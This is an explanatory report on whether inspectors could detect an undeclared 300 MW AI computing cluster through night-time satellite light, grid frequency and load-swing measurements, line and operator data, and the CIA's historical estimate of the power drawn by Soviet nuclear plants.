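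log(electricity) = β × log(light) + country effect + year effect + error

The coefficient β is the percentage change in electricity use associated with a 1% change in light. If β is 0.23, a country that becomes 10% brighter should use about 2.2% more electricity. The country effect accounts for constant features of a country, such as a large steel industry. The year effect accounts for changes that affect all countries at once, such as a change in the sensor.

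An inspector needs to know whether light follows changes in electricity use within a single country. The equation tests this only if it includes those two effects; otherwise it compares countries with one another. Falchetta and Noussan ran the equation both ways on 109 countries between 2012 and 2016. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that light explains, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the equation's prediction errors.

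| Income group | R² between countries | Typical error between countries | β within a country | Typical error within a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.92 | Factor of 1.4 | 0.18 (not significant) | 13% |
| Lower-middle | 0.82 | Factor of 1.8 | 0.23 | 8% |
| Upper-middle | 0.85 | Factor of 1.7 | 0.04 (not significant) | 5% |
| High | 0.65 | Factor of 2.5 | 0.001 (not significant) | 4% |

Night-time light clearly separates countries that use a lot of electricity from those that use little, but its estimate for a rich country is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5. Within a country, light reliably predicted changes in electricity use only in the lower-middle-income group. When the model includes a country effect, its error for rich countries is small, but only because their electricity use barely changed over the five years. The country effect already predicted their use well, and light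 added nothing.

Addison and Stewart (2015) found the same divide in *Nighttime Lights Revisited*. They noted that the strong correlations in earlier work came from comparing levels across places. When they looked at growth in the DMSP data, the relationships were weak and unstable, except for electricity use measured over ten-year intervals, which is far too long for an inspector to wait.

The total also depends on how analysts clean the images. Falchetta and Noussan set very faint pixels to zero because most of them were noise, which removed 77% of Canada's measured light and 67% of Russia's. They also removed extremely bright pixels, mostly gas flares at oil fields, and this cut Iraq's measured light by 61%.

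### A recent model of China

Wang, Wu and Niu (2025) fitted models to Chinese data from 2012 to 2023 in *Spatialisation of Electricity Consumption in China Based on Nighttime Light Remote Sensing*. Across provinces, light explained about 94% of the variation in electricity use in an average year. *Does China's Urban Development Satisfy Zipf's Law?* reports a similar result for 2012–2017, with an average R² of 0.89.

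The 94% applies to only 27 provinces. Inner Mongolia had no usable electricity data, and the researchers dropped Xinjiang, Tibet and Heilongjiang because they were far brighter than their electricity use would predict. They blamed gas flares in Xinjiang, military sites and auroras in Tibet, and burning crops in Heilongjiang. With Xinjiang included, R² was only about 0.5. An inspector would particularly want a working model for Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, which have large surpluses of wind and solar power.

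For China as a whole, a curve fitted to the twelve annual totals had an average error of 2.86% and a maximum of 9.56%. Its R² was 0.97, but the country's electricity use nearly doubled over the period, so almost any other quantity that grew steadily would also have fitted well. Monthly data from 2020 gave an R² of only 0.47. The researchers had just seven usable months, partly because cloud and long summer evenings spoiled the images from May to July.

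Checking smaller areas raises other problems. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *A novel classification regression method for gridded electric power consumption estimation* that the relationship between light and electricity differs between Chinese prefectures. A model fitted to one prefecture could therefore raise a false alarm in a neighbouring one.

### Using lights to check governments

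The best-known studies of this kind test economic growth figures. Henderson and colleagues compared night light recorded by DMSP satellites with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. A 1% increase in light was associated with about 0.28% more GDP. After they removed country averages and worldwide changes, light explained about a fifth of the remaining variation in GDP.

"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" treats official economic growth and the growth predicted from night lights as two imperfect measurements of the same thing. If their errors are unrelated, a weighted average is more accurate than either. For 30 countries with very poor statistics, the best weights were roughly equal, and the new estimates differed from the official ones by up to 3 percentage points a year.

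Henderson and colleagues also examined electricity use, mainly to compare it with light as a predictor of GDP, and found that the two worked about equally well. A 1% increase in reported electricity use went with 0.49% more light. Electricity use and worldwide yearly changes together explained 56% of the variation in light within countries. The researchers took the electricity figures as given, so their study doesn't show that light can expose false ones.

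Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. He measured how much official GDP rises when night-time light increases, and whether this varies with political freedom. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*, he measured freedom using annual scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in less free countries. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so an economy that grew by 3% would report about 4%.

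The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Martinez had tested whether the make-up of the economy, urbanisation or electricity use explained the gap, and that none of them did. These tests matter because economies may produce light differently under authoritarian rule, for example if growth there relies more on heavy industry. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections or in years of low growth. Differences in lighting are a less likely explanation for this pattern.

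Democracies may overstate their growth too. Chan used night-light images to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in support for the government. If democracies do overstate growth, comparing autocracies with them would show only how much more the autocracies overstate it.

The main limitation for an inspector is that Martinez's 35% is an average over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government falsified a particular figure. It also concerns overstated GDP, not understated electricity use. The study makes it more plausible that an autocracy would falsify official statistics, but it doesn't measure how accurate an autocracy's electricity data is.

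### Why a cluster hardly shows

Light is a useful guide to electricity use only if consumers turn a fairly steady share of their electricity into visible light. A cluster turns almost all of its electricity into heat. The 300 MW cluster in the example uses 2.63 TWh a year, enough for nearly 900,000 people in a country where annual use is 3,000 kilowatt-hours per person. A city that size is bright from space. The cluster might have lamps along its fence and over its car park, but if these drew 100 kilowatts, they would account for only 0.03% of the site's power.

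Heavy industry causes a similar problem. Henderson and colleagues observe that making more steel adds more visible light than writing more software, even if both add the same amount to GDP. But a smelter's light has little to do with how much power its cells use. If a cluster replaced a smelter, the site might look much the same at night, though infrared images could show the difference in heat.

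Changes in street lighting can also obscure any signal. VIIRS detects wavelengths of about 500 to 900 nanometres, so it misses the blue part of the light from white LEDs. When a city replaces orange sodium lamps with white LEDs, the satellite may record a drop even if the streets look just as bright to people. Cities at Night's *How use VIIRS Data* warns that trends will be false if the data can't capture this change.

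*Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes using daily Black Marble images from 2014 to 2022. It found that France had dimmed by 33%, Britain by 22% and the Netherlands by 21%. New lamps and energy-saving rules explain much of the dimming. Many French towns also switch off their streetlights after midnight, according to AlphaGalileo's *Satellites capture the glowing pulse of human civilization*. VIIRS passes over after these lights go out, so it misses light that DMSP would have recorded.

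For comparison, suppose the invented country's customers used an extra 2.63 TWh in ordinary ways, raising consumption from 106 to 108.63 TWh. By Henderson and colleagues' estimate, the country would become about 1.2% brighter. France dimmed by an average of about 1.2% every three or four months for nine years. Li and colleagues conclude that simple comparisons between light and indicators such as GDP can mislead.

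### A national example

The images can reveal a discrepancy only if the invented country counts the cluster's electricity in its total but records it as another use, such as cement-making or offices. The country then reports 108.63 TWh, while the model predicts about 106 TWh because the cluster adds almost no light. If the country leaves the cluster out of its figures, it reports 106 TWh, which matches the model's prediction, so the false figure appears to be correct.

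Even so, the discrepancy would be too small to detect reliably. If the country is in the lower-middle-income group, the model's typical error is 8%, or about 8.5 TWh. The cluster's 2.63 TWh is about 0.3 times that error. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the inspector would have about a 9% chance of noticing the discrepancy.

| Country | Annual electricity use | Typical error of the model | 2.63 TWh as a multiple of the error |
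|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,000 TWh | 286 TWh | 0.009 |
| Invented country | 106 TWh | 8.5 TWh | 0.3 |
| North Korea | 25 TWh | 3.2 TWh | 0.8 |
| A smaller lower-middle-income country | 15 TWh | 1.2 TWh | 2.2 |

The Chinese figure uses Wang, Wu and Niu's average error, and the others use Falchetta and Noussan's errors for each income group. All these figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured the errors on the same years they used to fit the models. North Korea publishes hardly any electricity data to compare with the images. In the smallest country, the cluster would raise reported electricity use by 18%, and an inspector would notice that increase without satellite images.

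### What the images can reveal

Night-light images are more useful when the cluster takes power from other users. In a country with no spare capacity, 300 MW for a cluster means 300 MW less for homes and factories, some of which may go dark. Li and colleagues found that Venezuela's night-time light fell by more than 26% as its economy and power system deteriorated. They also detected dimming from rolling blackouts in South Africa.

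An inspector's chance of seeing such cuts depends on their timing. If each district loses power for four hours a day at random times, a satellite that passes once a night should record it as dark on about five of every 30 clear nights. If the cuts always come in the early evening, when demand is often highest, VIIRS will miss them. An inspector who did see a district go dark would still have to rule out a failed power station or a fuel shortage. If the power stations appeared to be running normally, the inspector would then need to find out where their electricity was going.

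An inspector can also use the images to find a region that reports far more electricity use than its light suggests. Suppose a district of 300,000 people normally uses 1 TWh a year. With the cluster recorded under local industry, the district would report 3.63 TWh but look no brighter. If electricity use relative to light varies as much among such districts as it does among lower-middle-income countries, the reported figure would be about two standard deviations above what the district's light predicts. In a province that uses 10 TWh, the same cluster would raise the total by only 26%, well within the normal variation. A smelter would produce the same mismatch, so the inspector would need a list of the district's factories and what they make.

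The opposite mismatch, more light than the reported electricity use would suggest, can point to power that the statistics leave out. Shandong showed this mismatch in December 2020. Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that grid data doesn't fully cover the province's captive power plants, though they also mention busy ports and factories that work at night. Five years earlier, the Weiqiao aluminium group had misreported its electricity use in Shandong. But this kind of mismatch is more likely to reveal unreported factories and towns than an AI cluster, because a cluster adds so little light.

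A remote building site is the most promising target. VIIRS can detect fishing boats at sea, so floodlights and workers' housing should stand out in an empty desert. Even the older DMSP images showed Ilakaka in Madagascar grow from a truck stop with no detectable light into a visible town in the five years after prospectors found sapphires nearby in 1998. Daily images could show roughly when the builders arrived, even if the finished site were dark.

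An inspector looking for such a site would have to keep the faint pixels that Falchetta and Noussan deleted to get better national totals, and the always-dark places that Li and colleagues left out, because a new light in the desert might at first be only a faint pixel. The search would also produce many false leads. Li and colleagues estimate that sudden changes in light affected 2.05 million square kilometres over nine years, counting repeated changes at the same place. That is around a million pixels a year, and most of the sudden brightening came from new non-residential building and electrification. But few of those changes happen in empty deserts, where the inspector could check each new light with a sharp daytime photograph.

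## Measuring the grid directly: frequency, load swings and line flows

A cluster gives off almost no light, but the current it draws affects the grid in ways an inspector can measure without relying on the host state's figures. A ministry that can change its published statistics still can't make the frequency at one wall socket differ from the frequency on the rest of the grid.

Mains electricity alternates 50 times a second in most countries and 60 times in North America. In a synchronous grid all the generators turn in step, so the frequency is almost the same everywhere, even across a border. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Grid-wide performance monitoring* describes a network of more than 300 sensors that the laboratory runs with the University of Tennessee. The sensors take their readings from ordinary 120-volt outlets. Voltage, distortion of the electrical wave and the power flowing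 along each line are local, so the inspector has to measure them near the load.

### How far 300 MW moves the frequency

When a large load switches on, the generators slow down slightly until their controls supply more power. For a sudden change,

power change = stiffness × frequency change

where stiffness is the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by one hertz. On a grid with a stiffness of 20,000 MW per hertz, switching on the whole 300 MW example at once would lower the frequency by

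300 MW ÷ 20,000 MW per Hz = 0.015 Hz.

On the large grids of continental Europe and eastern North America, the frequency normally varies by about 0.02 Hz either side of its target as people and factories change their electricity use. The cluster starting up would look like part of this normal variation.

A given change in load moves the frequency much more on a small grid than on a large one. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that data centres in Dublin cut their demand by 387 MW in May 2025, and the frequency rose from about 50.02 to 50.341 Hz. That implies a stiffness of about 1,200 MW per hertz, so a 300 MW change would move the frequency by 0.25 Hz, which a socket sensor anywhere on the island would record. In July 2026 about 3,800 MW of data centres in Virginia left the grid, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the resulting frequency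 as 60.092 Hz. If it started at exactly 60 Hz, the stiffness was about 41,000 MW per hertz, and 300 MW would move the frequency by only 0.007 Hz.

Small changes in power are hard to measure even when analysts know when they happened. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (Dulal, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used sensors plugged into wall sockets to estimate the stiffness of the eastern American grid from power plant failures of known size. Its yearly trend includes only failures above 800 MW because smaller ones gave scattered results.

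A steady load affects the grid's frequency only briefly, because within minutes the operator raises generation to match the new demand and the frequency returns to its target. After that, a sensor plugged into a socket gives the same reading whether or not the cluster exists. A real site would also start up hall by hall over weeks or months, and on the 20,000 MW grid a 10 MW step would change the frequency by only 0.0005 Hz.

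### Power swings during training

A cluster's power draw may fluctuate while it trains a model. Thousands of chips compute in near lockstep, stop to exchange results, then compute again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when it stops computing to communicate, so a load of 35 MW could drop to 7 MW. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which the swings repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also attributes swings to pauses when all the chips wait for the system to save its progress.

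Dominion Energy, the utility that supplies much of Virginia, has recorded these swings on a real grid. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree et al., 2026) analyses readings from a 100 MW AI training load. Its power rose and fell once every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz), with a second component at 0.8 Hz. The pattern changed abruptly every few days, probably because the operators had changed the training job, and some patterns came back later.

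Dominion had more than a year of data and knew the customer was there, but according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, its engineers first mistook the swings for a stability problem. Large grids have natural oscillations, often between 0.1 and 1 Hz, as generators in one region swing against those in another. To tell a customer's swings from these, an inspector would look for a narrow peak with further peaks at exact multiples of its frequency, and for sudden changes of rhythm. A natural oscillation usually has a broader peak that drifts with grid conditions.

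### Detecting a swing from far away

Swings this fast are over before most generator controls respond, so the stiffness formula doesn't apply. What limits the frequency change is the energy stored in the spinning generators. For a smooth swing,

frequency swing = f × A ÷ (2 × E × 2πr)

where f is the grid's normal frequency, A is how far the power rises above its average, E is the stored energy and r is the number of swings per second. Suppose the cluster averages 300 MW but swings between 225 and 375 MW at 0.4 Hz, on a 50 Hz grid whose generators store 1.5 million megawatt-seconds. Then

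50 × 75 ÷ (2 × 1,500,000 × 2π × 0.4) = about 0.0005 Hz.

That is far smaller than the ordinary variation in frequency, but a regular rhythm is easier to find than a single step because the inspector can average over thousands of cycles. A sensor that takes ten readings a second collects 36,000 in an hour. If each has an independent random error of 0.001 Hz, the error in the estimated swing is 0.001 × √(2 ÷ 36,000), or less than 0.00001 Hz. The true error would be larger because real errors aren't independent and training steps vary in length. This suggests that a socket sensor could pick up a strong, regular swing, but nobody seems to have found an unknown training run this way.

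Large power swings can travel long distances. In 2019 a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports that the oscillation lasted 18 minutes and was still 50 MW when it reached New England. An inspector there could have mistaken the turbine fault for an AI cluster. For AI loads, the evidence on long-distance effects comes from simulation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) used models of two North American grids and found that training swings could amplify oscillations across a wide area.

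### Tracing a swing to its source

An inspector with several sensors can compare the size and timing of the swing at each. The swing is usually largest near its source, but if it matches one of the grid's natural oscillations, it can be large hundreds of kilometres away.

Grid sensors can narrow down the location of a data centre that causes an oscillation. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) studied a 14.7 Hz oscillation in Dominion's network that made lights flicker at substations for about two hours. Recorders at five substations showed that it was strongest in an area with a cluster of data centres. The researchers had no recorder at one of the three data-centre substations and little information about the equipment inside the buildings. The data centre's owner later confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that protect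 servers from power cuts. The site wasn't training AI, so the case provides little evidence about whether sensors can recognise a training run.

If the host state has divided the cluster among several regions, a shared rhythm could link the sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index of how closely the loads at different substations move together. For N similar sites, where each pair has a correlation of ρ,

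index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N.

For ten unrelated sites, the index is 0.1. If the correlation between them rises to 0.5, the index rises to 0.55. The method worked well in a simulated grid with three AI data centres, but a real inspector wouldn't know in advance which substations to compare. The method would also work less well on sites that use a training technique such as DiLoCo, because they needn't stay synchronised between exchanges.

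### What smoothing removes

AI companies have ordinary reasons to reduce these swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips dummy calculations during pauses so that their power use doesn't fall. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA jointly proposed combining software, chip controls and batteries, and NVIDIA has since put energy storage into the power supplies of some of its server racks. The *EasyRider* prototype also works at the rack. When the chips' power use drops by 80%, it spreads the change in the rack's demand on the grid over tens of seconds.

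Some utilities now limit these swings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, in the south-eastern United States, limits a site's swings to 10 MW if they repeat between once every ten seconds and five times a second, and to 2.5 MW if they repeat faster than that, up to 55 times a second. In the example above, a 10 MW swing would move the grid's frequency by less than 0.0001 Hz. The absence of a swing is therefore weak evidence that there is no cluster. It isn't evidence of concealment either, because an honest operator would smooth its load too.

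Smoothing doesn't reduce the average load. A battery returns most of the energy it absorbs, and dummy calculations use extra electricity. If chips spend 80% of each cycle at full power and the rest at 20%, they average 84% of full power. Filling the gaps completely with dummy calculations would raise their electricity use by 19%. The line to the site would still carry about 300 MW.

### Sudden drops after a fault

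Batteries and backup generators can also make a data centre more noticeable. When lightning or a damaged line briefly lowers the voltage, many data centres switch to their own supply. The Virginia event of July 2026 began with a single fault on a 230-kilovolt line, which the protection equipment cleared correctly. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that it was the largest such loss of load in PJM's history. A site that switches to backup generators typically stays off the grid for at least 20 to 30 minutes.

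A hidden cluster that reacted this way would remove 300 MW of load from the grid at a moment the host state hadn't chosen. Wide-area sensors can already detect such losses from the voltage, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, but the inspector would have to distinguish the cluster from other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines. Mines were involved in 28 of the 32 drops of at least 100 MW that the Texas grid operator analysed. The same site can also react differently to similar dips. One in Virginia shed about a fifth of its load in one dip and all of it in a slightly milder one.

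### What each level of access would give

| Access | What the inspector could learn about the 300 MW example | Shown on real grids | Still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket sensor | A sudden start or stop on a small grid, perhaps a strong regular swing | Detecting large load losses | Finding an unknown training run |
| Sensor beside a suspect line | Roughly how much power the line carries, and when | Estimating the output of power stations | Measuring a suspected cluster |
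| Operator records | Which substation supplies the load, and its daily pattern | Separating data centres from homes | Finding a cluster the operator is hiding |
| Inspectors' own meters | The site's exact power use and any swings | Recording a known 100 MW training load | Use under an AI agreement |

A sensor beside a power line can measure its magnetic field, which rises and falls with the current. A 300 MW load supplied at 230 kilovolts draws about 750 amperes. That current would produce a field of one or two microteslas about 30 metres from a typical overhead line, which a handheld meter can detect. Converting the field into megawatts requires the line's voltage and the position of its wires. The American company Genscape used this method to sell traders estimates of power stations' output. It should work just as well on the line to a data centre, provided the cable isn't buried and the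 inspector can get close to it, which the host state could prevent by refusing access to the area.

Grid operators already hold much better data. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) used a program to sort 46 transformers in northern Virginia by the shape and variability of their load over two summer days. The program put seven in a group whose load followed the daily temperature, which the researchers identified as homes and ordinary businesses. The other 39 had a daily range only about a fifth to a quarter as large, and the researchers attributed them to data centres. They had no customer records to confirm this, and one transformer can supply both kinds of customer.

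Those readings came about every four seconds, too slowly to capture a swing that repeats every 2.5 seconds, but they would still show a constant 300 MW load. If the operator deleted the cluster from one line's record, the recorded power entering the substation would no longer match the recorded power leaving it. To hide the load, the operator would have to alter records from several substations consistently, every few seconds, for years.

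But operators may not know what a customer is doing. Maksimov notes that American grid operators lack data centres' real-time consumption profiles. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that develop within seconds. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. Under these, companies that own transmission lines should install fault recorders at computing sites, and grid planners should ask whether each site is for AI training, other computing or cryptocurrency mining.

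Companies had to respond to the alert by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring its advice. Its board adopted the first binding standards for computing loads in October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. These measures concern declared sites, but they would give an inspector a longer list of known computing loads to rule out.

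The inspector's own meter at the grid connection would give the most reliable figure for the site's power use, but it would need to record fast enough to capture the swings of interest. Dominion's stored data contained 30 readings a second, and at that rate a 14.7 Hz oscillation looks identical to one at 15.3 Hz. The researchers needed a six-minute recording of the full electrical wave to tell which it was. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering such recordings alongside standard sensors, because continuous recordings produce very large amounts of data. Standard sensors may be enough just to detect a fast oscillation. *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* (2026) found in simulations that they can do so reliably, even though they underestimate the oscillation's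 size.

A meter at the grid connection measures how much power a site draws, but not how much computing it does. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a site's demand falls by 20%, the voltage and current can settle at exactly the same values whether the chips are doing less work or a fifth of the site has switched to batteries. In the second case, all the chips could still be running. To tell which has happened, an inspector would need a fast recording of the drop itself or data from the computers inside.

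## How the CIA estimated the power used by Soviet nuclear plants

In the late 1950s, without meters or grid records, the CIA estimated how much power reached the Soviet Union's secret nuclear plants. This is the closest historical precedent for an inspector trying to measure a hidden cluster's electricity use. Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret 1967 article that the agency released in 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves made the estimate, starting from a magazine photograph.

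### Why enrichment used so much electricity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. In the 1950s the main way to enrich it was gaseous diffusion. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and pumps it through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster than those containing uranium-238, so slightly more of them get through. Jordan (1967), in *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, gives the most that one pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. It is the square root of the ratio of the two molecules' masses:

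√(352 ÷ 349) = 1.00429.

Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by almost 1,300. That would take about 1,700 perfect passes through the barrier. Real stages separate less, so Jordan estimates that about 3,000 are needed. Each stage has a compressor to push the gas through the barrier and a cooler to remove the heat of compression.

Electricity therefore limited how much uranium a plant could enrich. Lowenhaupt treats output as directly proportional to power, which is true as long as the equipment stays the same. If the CIA knew a plant's power use and efficiency, it could estimate how much bomb material the plant made.

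### A photograph of a control room

The CIA was interested in three sites in the Urals, an industrial region east of Moscow. Verkh Neyvinsk had a diffusion plant, Kyshtym made plutonium, and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura had an unknown purpose. The Soviet Union treated the region's electricity supply as secret and censored everything published about it. The CIA had only two serious studies of the whole network, both German intelligence reports from 1944.

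Two groups worked on the problem. Economists estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what ordinary industry and towns used. Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, traced the power stations and lines near each site. Their managers doubted that either method would produce a reliable figure.

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph, from the popular Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*, of the control room in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture. Neither man knew what the diagram's symbols meant.

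Reeves first recognised a hydroelectric station on the Kama river, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. Other publications reported two 220-kilovolt lines from that station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the large panel in the middle of the board as the substation. He followed another line from there to a power station whose panel had eight of what looked like generator symbols. British engineers had visited that station in 1957 and counted eight generators. They had also counted five generators at a second station, whose panel had five of the symbols.

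From these matches, Reeves learned how to read the symbols and that the board covered most of the Urals but included only lines of 110 kilovolts or more. Three large substations were in places where no city needed them, so these were probably the nuclear sites.

### From power lines to megawatts

The photograph did not show some of the most important lines. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals described one of them, a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" that had entered service in 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Pictures from a camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union then showed that the route bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, a large industrial city on the way. He concluded that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two nuclear sites.

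Once he had mapped the network, he could calculate the flows, because the power entering any point on a grid must equal the power leaving it. Suppose a station generates 500 MW and has three outlets: a town that uses 60 MW, a line that carries 90 MW to the next city, and a closed site. The site must be getting the remaining 350 MW. The real calculation was harder because Verkh Neyvinsk received power over ten lines from several stations, and power divides among parallel lines according to their electrical properties.

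Reeves needed about three months to understand the photograph and two more to work out what it implied. He gave his estimates in April 1959.

| Site | Estimated power | Stated range | Check from the air, July 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW | 850–1,150 MW | About 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW | 105–195 MW | Hidden by cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | None given | Substations as he had deduced |

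Analysts checked the estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk by studying U-2 spy plane photographs of the site's electrical equipment. If they were right that the estimate was 10% too high, the plant drew about 910 MW, well within Reeves's range. But their figure was also an American estimate, and no Soviet meter reading has confirmed it.

Reeves was this accurate partly because the errors in Reeves's method depended on the size of the site, while the economists' errors depended on the size of the region. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. If ordinary customers used 5,000 MW and the economists knew that figure to within 5%, an estimate made by subtraction could be wrong by 250 MW. That is more than Kyshtym used, and almost as much as the 300 MW example. Economists and engineers later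 spent a year combining their work into a history of the sites' power supply from 1947 to 1957.

The CIA could not tell what a site did from its power use alone. After the U-2 flight, analysts identified Nizhnyaya Tura as a place where the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin's history from the Soviet side, lists the site as having enriched uranium until the late 1950s and assembled warheads after that. Either enrichment or warhead assembly could have accounted for a load of up to 100 MW.

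### Open and secret sources

Most of Reeves's evidence came from published sources, at least by his own later count, which Lowenhaupt thought might be too low.

| Evidence | Amount | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet newspapers and technical journals | 103 references | Open | Generators, line lengths, construction dates |
| Visits by foreign delegations | 4 reports | Official visits | Number of generators |
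| Returned prisoners of war | 11 reports | Secret | Lines around Sverdlovsk |
| Photographs taken on the ground | About 25 | Mostly secret | Lines around Sverdlovsk |
| Balloon photographs | Several | Secret | Exact routes of lines |

The press references make up nearly three quarters of the items Reeves counted, but he needed the secret material to answer questions that the press could not. For example, he didn't know the location of Sverdlovsk's main substation to within 20 miles until he checked the balloon pictures. An inspector could now get that kind of information from commercial satellite images, and so could probably map the whole network without secret sources.

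Secret sources had also helped the CIA locate the nuclear sites. The National Security Archive has published CIA reports based on interviews in 1954–55 with Germans who had worked in the Soviet nuclear programme. Such witnesses were most clearly useful at Tomsk, in Siberia, as Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes. A German tailor held prisoner there had seen 12,000 convicts go to work on a fenced site in 1949, and his Russian supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. Another former resident's fur hat carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. In August 1957, a U-2 photographed the place the tailor had described, and the images showed a nuclear complex covering about 40 square miles.

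The Tomsk diffusion plant was about a sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which drew about 2,000 MW. If power use was proportional to size, the Tomsk plant drew about 330 MW, close to the 300 MW example. It had a power station of about 400 MW on site and got more power from the regional grid. But analysts studied the power supply only after they had found the complex through witnesses and a contaminated hat.

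### How much American electricity went into enrichment

Writers often quote much larger figures for the American programme's electricity use than the records support. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy booklet, states that by the end of the war the Oak Ridge plants used one-seventh of the power produced in the United States. The claim comes from Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan District.

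In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked Nichols's claim about Oak Ridge's share of US electricity against wartime records. Oak Ridge's use peaked in August 1945, when it consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 MW. That was 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million kilowatt-hours the United States was generating each month. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, rather than the whole country. Oak Ridge's connections could carry 310 MW, about an eighth of the authority's 2,507 MW capacity. Most of the electricity went to an electromagnetic method of enrichment, which the United States abandoned after the war in favour of diffusion.

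The share became much larger in the 1950s, when the government expanded Oak Ridge and built diffusion plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* has a separate column for nuclear energy, and the column covers all the programme's sites.

| Year | Nuclear programme's use | Total US use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 3.1 TWh | 275 TWh | 1.1% |
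| 1950 | 3.8 TWh | 396 TWh | 1.0% |
| 1954 | 26.6 TWh | 554 TWh | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 60.7 TWh | 689 TWh | 8.8% |
| 1957 | 58.9 TWh | 720 TWh | 8.2% |
| 1970 | 19.7 TWh | 1,642 TWh | 1.2% |

The 1956 peak equals the use of 23 clusters like the 300 MW example. Some reading notes, *books/Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, quote a lower figure for 1957, 6.7%, from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*. The Census Bureau includes electricity that the nuclear sites generated for themselves, which may explain the difference if the lower figure counts only purchased power. The Census Bureau's 8.2% is the better figure for total use. The one-seventh claim is wrong for every year in the series.

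### Comparing enrichment with computing

Reeves's method could work on an AI cluster, because a cluster also draws a large, steady load through high-voltage lines. But diffusion plants were much easier to pick out from other electricity users. The next table compares each load with its region's generating capacity and with national electricity production. The last row assumes a Chinese province with 100,000 MW of capacity; several provinces have more.

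| Load | Power | Share of regional capacity | Share of national electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 269 MW | 11% | 0.9% |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, Reeves's estimate | 1,000 MW | 15% | About 4% |
| 300 MW example in the Urals around 1960 | 300 MW | 5% | About 1% |
| 300 MW example in a Chinese province today | 300 MW | 0.3% | 0.03% |

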